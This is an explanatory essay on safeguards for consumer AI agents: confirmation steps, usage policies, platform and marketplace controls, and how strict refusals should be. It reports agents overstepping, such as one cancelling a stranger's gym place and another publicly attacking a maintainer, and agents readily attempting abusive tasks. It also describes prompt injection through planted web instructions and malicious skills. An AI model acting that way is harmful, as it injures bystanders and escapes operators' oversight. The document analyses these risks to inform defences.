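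Refusals seem to have been weaker in agents than in chatbots. hCaptcha, a company that sells tools for keeping bots off websites, gave consumer browser agents a series of abusive tasks, such as resetting the password for a friend's email, and saw few refusals. Perplexity's Comet refused occasionally, but hCaptcha concluded that another agent, Manus, "acts like an attacker's assistant". hCaptcha has an obvious interest in making agents look dangerous, and its testers weren't really attacking anyone. But in academic tests, GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now old models, attempted more harmful tasks when they controlled a browser than when they answered in a chat.

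An agent also has a harder judgement to make than a chatbot. A user who asks for help with a friend's forgotten password may well be acting at the friend's request, but the wording would be the same if they weren't. The flat bans that worked best in the study by Köbis and colleagues would be hard to write for a case like this.

### Before an action goes through

Current consumer agents such as Muse and Dots wait for the user's approval before taking at least some actions. This is most useful for preventing harm that nobody wanted. If the gym agent had asked before cancelling a stranger's place, its user would presumably have said no, since he tried to undo the cancellation as soon as he heard about it.

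However, the question has to describe what the agent is about to do, including any effect on other people. The user would have said yes to "Shall I move you up the waiting list?" without approving the effect on the stranger, which the question doesn't mention.

Confirmation also protects the operator from attackers. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an irreversible action taken without confirmation as one way an attack on an OpenClaw agent can play out. If an attacker has planted instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, a pause gives the operator a chance to notice.

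Asking for approval before an agent acts doesn't stop an operator who wants the harm, because that operator will approve it. It also fails when people stop reading the questions or turn them off, as experienced Claude Code users often do and MJ Rathbun's operator did.

Even so, a mediocre confirmation step could prevent more harm than a perfect goal filter. In the invented example of 110 injuries, blocking every hostile goal would prevent 10, while a confirmation step that caught only one in five of the 100 injuries from ordinary goals would prevent 20. Nobody seems to have measured the share that confirmation steps actually catch, and it probably varies a lot between purchases, which users understand, and server commands, which many don't.

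The companies' rules have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned the automation of "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The version in force since 20 November 2026 refers instead to "high-stakes actions", which OpenAI defines to include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. Housing is on the list of sensitive areas, so a person would probably need to check a rental application before an agent sends it, but probably wouldn't need to check a request to join a gym's waiting list.

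Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets more detailed rules for agents that control machinery. A qualified person must be able to watch dangerous equipment and shut it down whenever necessary. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe condition if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must limit things like speed and force. This last requirement is the strongest because it still works when the model is wrong and the person isn't watching. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

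### Rules and accounts

Most ordinary operators come under at least one company's rules, and an agent that posts on X comes under two. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) and X's *Automation rules* (2026) both cover automated activity directly, as OpenAI's policy does. The most relevant wording for agents is:

| Company | Date of current rules | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In force from 20 November 2026 | Bans "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" |
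| Anthropic | In force from 12 November 2026 | Makes users "responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" follow the policy |
| X | Updated April 2026 | Any AI reply bot "requires prior written and explicit approval from X" |

Anthropic addressed agents in its *Usage policy update* (2025), which took effect that September. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that Claude has since taken on longer and more independent work, and that most of the latest changes clarify existing rules. A separate help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, gives examples of prohibited uses, including coordinating harassment across several platforms, manipulating online polls, reporting people in bulk, and changing another person's account without permission.

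Anthropic's rule on responsibility covers what agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, with no exception for operators who weren't watching. The same policy forbids using Claude to humiliate or harass individuals. If MJ Rathbun had used Claude for its post about Shambaugh, its operator would probably have breached the policy as currently worded, even without ordering the attack. Anthropic would not need to determine which of Shambaugh's three explanations was right to find a breach. The drawback is that the rule treats a careless operator much like a malicious one, although Anthropic can choose a milder penalty. Penalties range from a warning to slower or limited access to closing the account.

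OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) set out separate guidelines for the company's earlier agent. Users had to be at least 18 and could not use the agent to write false reviews, set up fake shops or hide AI's role. They also could not use it to automate stock trading or other investment transactions, which ruled out one of the more obvious ways to pursue the goal "make money".

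X's rules focus more on where automated posts appear than on who wrote them. X allows automated posts for entertainment or novelty, but not automated activity that promotes violence. It requires consent before an automated reply, bans automated likes, and holds account holders "ultimately responsible" for what applications do with their accounts. According to X's *About automated account labels*, automated accounts must carry a label so readers know that no person is running them. ChaosGPT posted its own tweets and replied to nobody, so it would not have needed X's approval as a reply bot, but its call for the elimination of human beings would be harder to reconcile with the ban on promoting violence.

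Rules like these depend on operators admitting that an account is automated, so X has also used technical limits. Çelebi (2026) reports in *Social media platform X adds built-in disclosure tool for ads* that X has restricted replies by programs to reduce AI-generated spam. People who automate the website instead of using X's official interface for programs risk permanent suspension.

Platforms suspend accounts after the harm, or at least after the attempt. Twitter suspended ChaosGPT's account 15 days after the video appeared, and by then the video had done what its maker probably wanted. Closing an account is more useful for preventing repeat attempts. Few people whose custom GPTs were removed by OpenAI seem to have made similar ones, perhaps because they didn't care enough to try again.

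A banned user who still wants an agent can try another account or another company. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning under a new account and forbids others from lending them one. It can ban them again for this, but it may not recognise them. An innocent person banned by mistake can lose an agent that handles their work and email. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

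### Where the agent turns up

The clearest apparent success was on Moltbook. Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, 32.1% of all those posted up to 5 February, and that they had posted almost all of theirs on that day. Their share then fell to 0.5%, which Li's abstract attributes to "platform intervention".

The paper never describes an intervention, though. Elsewhere, Li writes only that the four accounts effectively stopped, which could also have happened because their operator had finished or run out of money. The size of the fall is also doubtful. Li collected every comment up to 5 February, about 405,700, but only about 41,000 from the following days, mostly from posts with many comments. The four accounts had left at least 97% of their comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, so a sample of busy posts could easily have missed them if they had continued.

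The original four accounts probably slowed down or stopped, but their drop in activity is poor evidence that Moltbook had found a way to prevent floods, because other accounts partly replaced them. One posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours and another posted 6,705, apparently from a script.

The restart on 3 February, when operators had to reconnect their agents by hand, better shows what happens when a platform becomes harder for everyone to use. Li compared posts from before the breach with posts from the first days after it and found that promotional posts had risen from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total, while casual social posts had fallen by about 60%. Li concludes that people with something to sell came back fastest. More advertisers might have arrived anyway as the site became famous, but the result fits a general problem with using inconvenience as a safeguard, which is that people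 who were only playing are the most likely to give up.

Moltbook also makes agents pass a test before they post. *When Agents Talk* notes that people can get past it and then use a program to post through an agent's account. Even a perfect test wouldn't keep out hostile posts, because an agent with a hostile SOUL.md would pass as easily as any other.

Agents also pick up instructions from the skills their operators install. ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, is a natural place to screen them, because one check could protect everyone who installs a skill. Jin and colleagues treat malicious skills from ClawHub as a real route for attack. Among the most discussed posts by agents on Moltbook, security incidents and malicious skills were the third-largest topic, with 113 of 4,943 posts. Neither source measures how many bad skills a check would catch. Screening would protect operators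 from people who make malicious skills, but it would do little about an operator who wants a harmful skill and can write one.

Open-source projects have the advantage that they can judge a contribution without judging the person. Matplotlib's rule that a human must be involved in new code helped keep out MJ Rathbun's change. Such a rule relies on contributors being honest about how they work and volunteers having time to check.

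A project can bar agents from contributing, but it can't stop a rejected agent from complaining elsewhere, as MJ Rathbun and Wikipedia's Tom both did. Such a rule may even increase the risk to the volunteer who enforces it, and the project can do little about this except let maintainers reject agents' work anonymously.

### Software that nobody can recall

A developer who releases an agent as open-source software can give it safer defaults but can't withdraw existing copies or stop operators from changing the code. Jin and colleagues describe OpenClaw as built around a gateway that the operator hosts, which connects the agent to services such as WhatsApp and Slack and manages access to it. Because these controls are on the operator's machine, OpenClaw's developer can't stop the agent for every user at once, the way a company that runs its own agent can.

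The model provider is often the last company that can shut an agent down. In April 2023, a commenter in an online discussion of Auto-GPT took some comfort in OpenAI's ability to stop a dangerous agent by banning it from GPT-4, but noted that an agent running on an open-source model could not be stopped this way. Operators can now download capable models and run them on their own hardware, without an account that a provider could close.

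Operators who rent their models can rent from several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, so each company can stop only the part of the agent's work that runs on its own model. If one company bans the operator, the agent may carry on with another company's model, perhaps one that refuses fewer requests. Jin and colleagues list security, privacy, ethics and traceability (the ability to work out afterwards who and what caused an action) as the four main problems with OpenClaw.

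Providers have tightened access, though partly for reasons unrelated to users' goals. *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (The AI Report, 2026) describes a February change to how people could connect outside agents to Claude. Anthropic's current policy bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. This may have led some OpenClaw operators to switch providers, but it applied whether they used their agents to sort email or to harass a stranger.

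Under OpenAI's newest rule, in effect since 20 November, platforms need the company's approval before they give others direct access to its models. An application doesn't need approval just because it uses a model for its own features. The rule could give OpenAI some influence over platforms whose individual users it can't see, but it doesn't cover other companies' models.

As a result, the websites, banks and projects that agents deal with may have to do more to limit what agents do to them. They can do this whichever model an agent uses, but they have less information than the model's provider because they see the agent's action without the goal behind it.

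### How strict to be with curious users

hCaptcha argues for strictness. It treats an agent's willingness to attempt an abusive task as a failure of care by the company that made it, even when the person asking is a tester. OpenAI's rules take a similar line on uninvited testers. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and getting around its safeguards in the same list as threats, terrorism and weapons. "I only wanted to see whether it would refuse" is therefore no defence, and could even amount to admitting a breach.

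Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed would disagree, because they wanted somebody to test models in public. In an April 2023 discussion of Auto-GPT, one commenter similarly thought the ChaosGPT experiment might be the best possible move, because the model was too weak to succeed and the public would see how readily someone would ask it to try. Others were unimpressed, and one warned that people were underestimating how close the danger was.

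In the same policy, OpenAI also promises users the freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI" and says that it updates its rules partly to keep them from being too restrictive. It can reconcile these aims with its prohibitions because it may approve exceptions case by case, but a hobbyist is unlikely to apply for one.

Anthropic tries to separate curious users from malicious ones. It tells users that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". It bans impersonation but allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. Researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic still forbids people to intentionally bypass its guardrails without prior authorisation, and since November it has also banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. Some people who provoke chatbots for fun would break one of these last two rules.

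These exceptions suit professionals better than the people who typed "destroy humanity" as a joke. The cannabis farm inventory worker whom Inie and colleagues interviewed may not qualify for a research programme. The satire exception applies to impersonation and does not cover every joke about violence.

Strict refusal probably deters some harm. Someone tempted to send a nasty message on impulse may drop the idea if the agent won't write it. But the players who compete to get forbidden answers enjoy being refused, and determined people can try another model. Strictness therefore works best on people who only weakly want to do harm, and it also stops many people who don't want to do any.

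If a company accepts testing as an excuse, people who mean harm will claim to be testing, and the company has little way to check. In the invented example, 20 of the 1,000 people who type a hostile goal mean it. Refusing them all would frustrate 980 people to stop 20. That is justified if a single success could kill people but not if the worst result is a rude poem, so one level of strictness can't be right for both.

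It also matters whether the agent can reach anyone else. A company could let people give absurd or hostile goals to an agent in a closed test environment, and be much stricter once the agent has an email account or a credit card. That would still allow most jokes and much research. It would not help when the agent's output is itself dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen, because someone who asked out of curiosity could pass them on.
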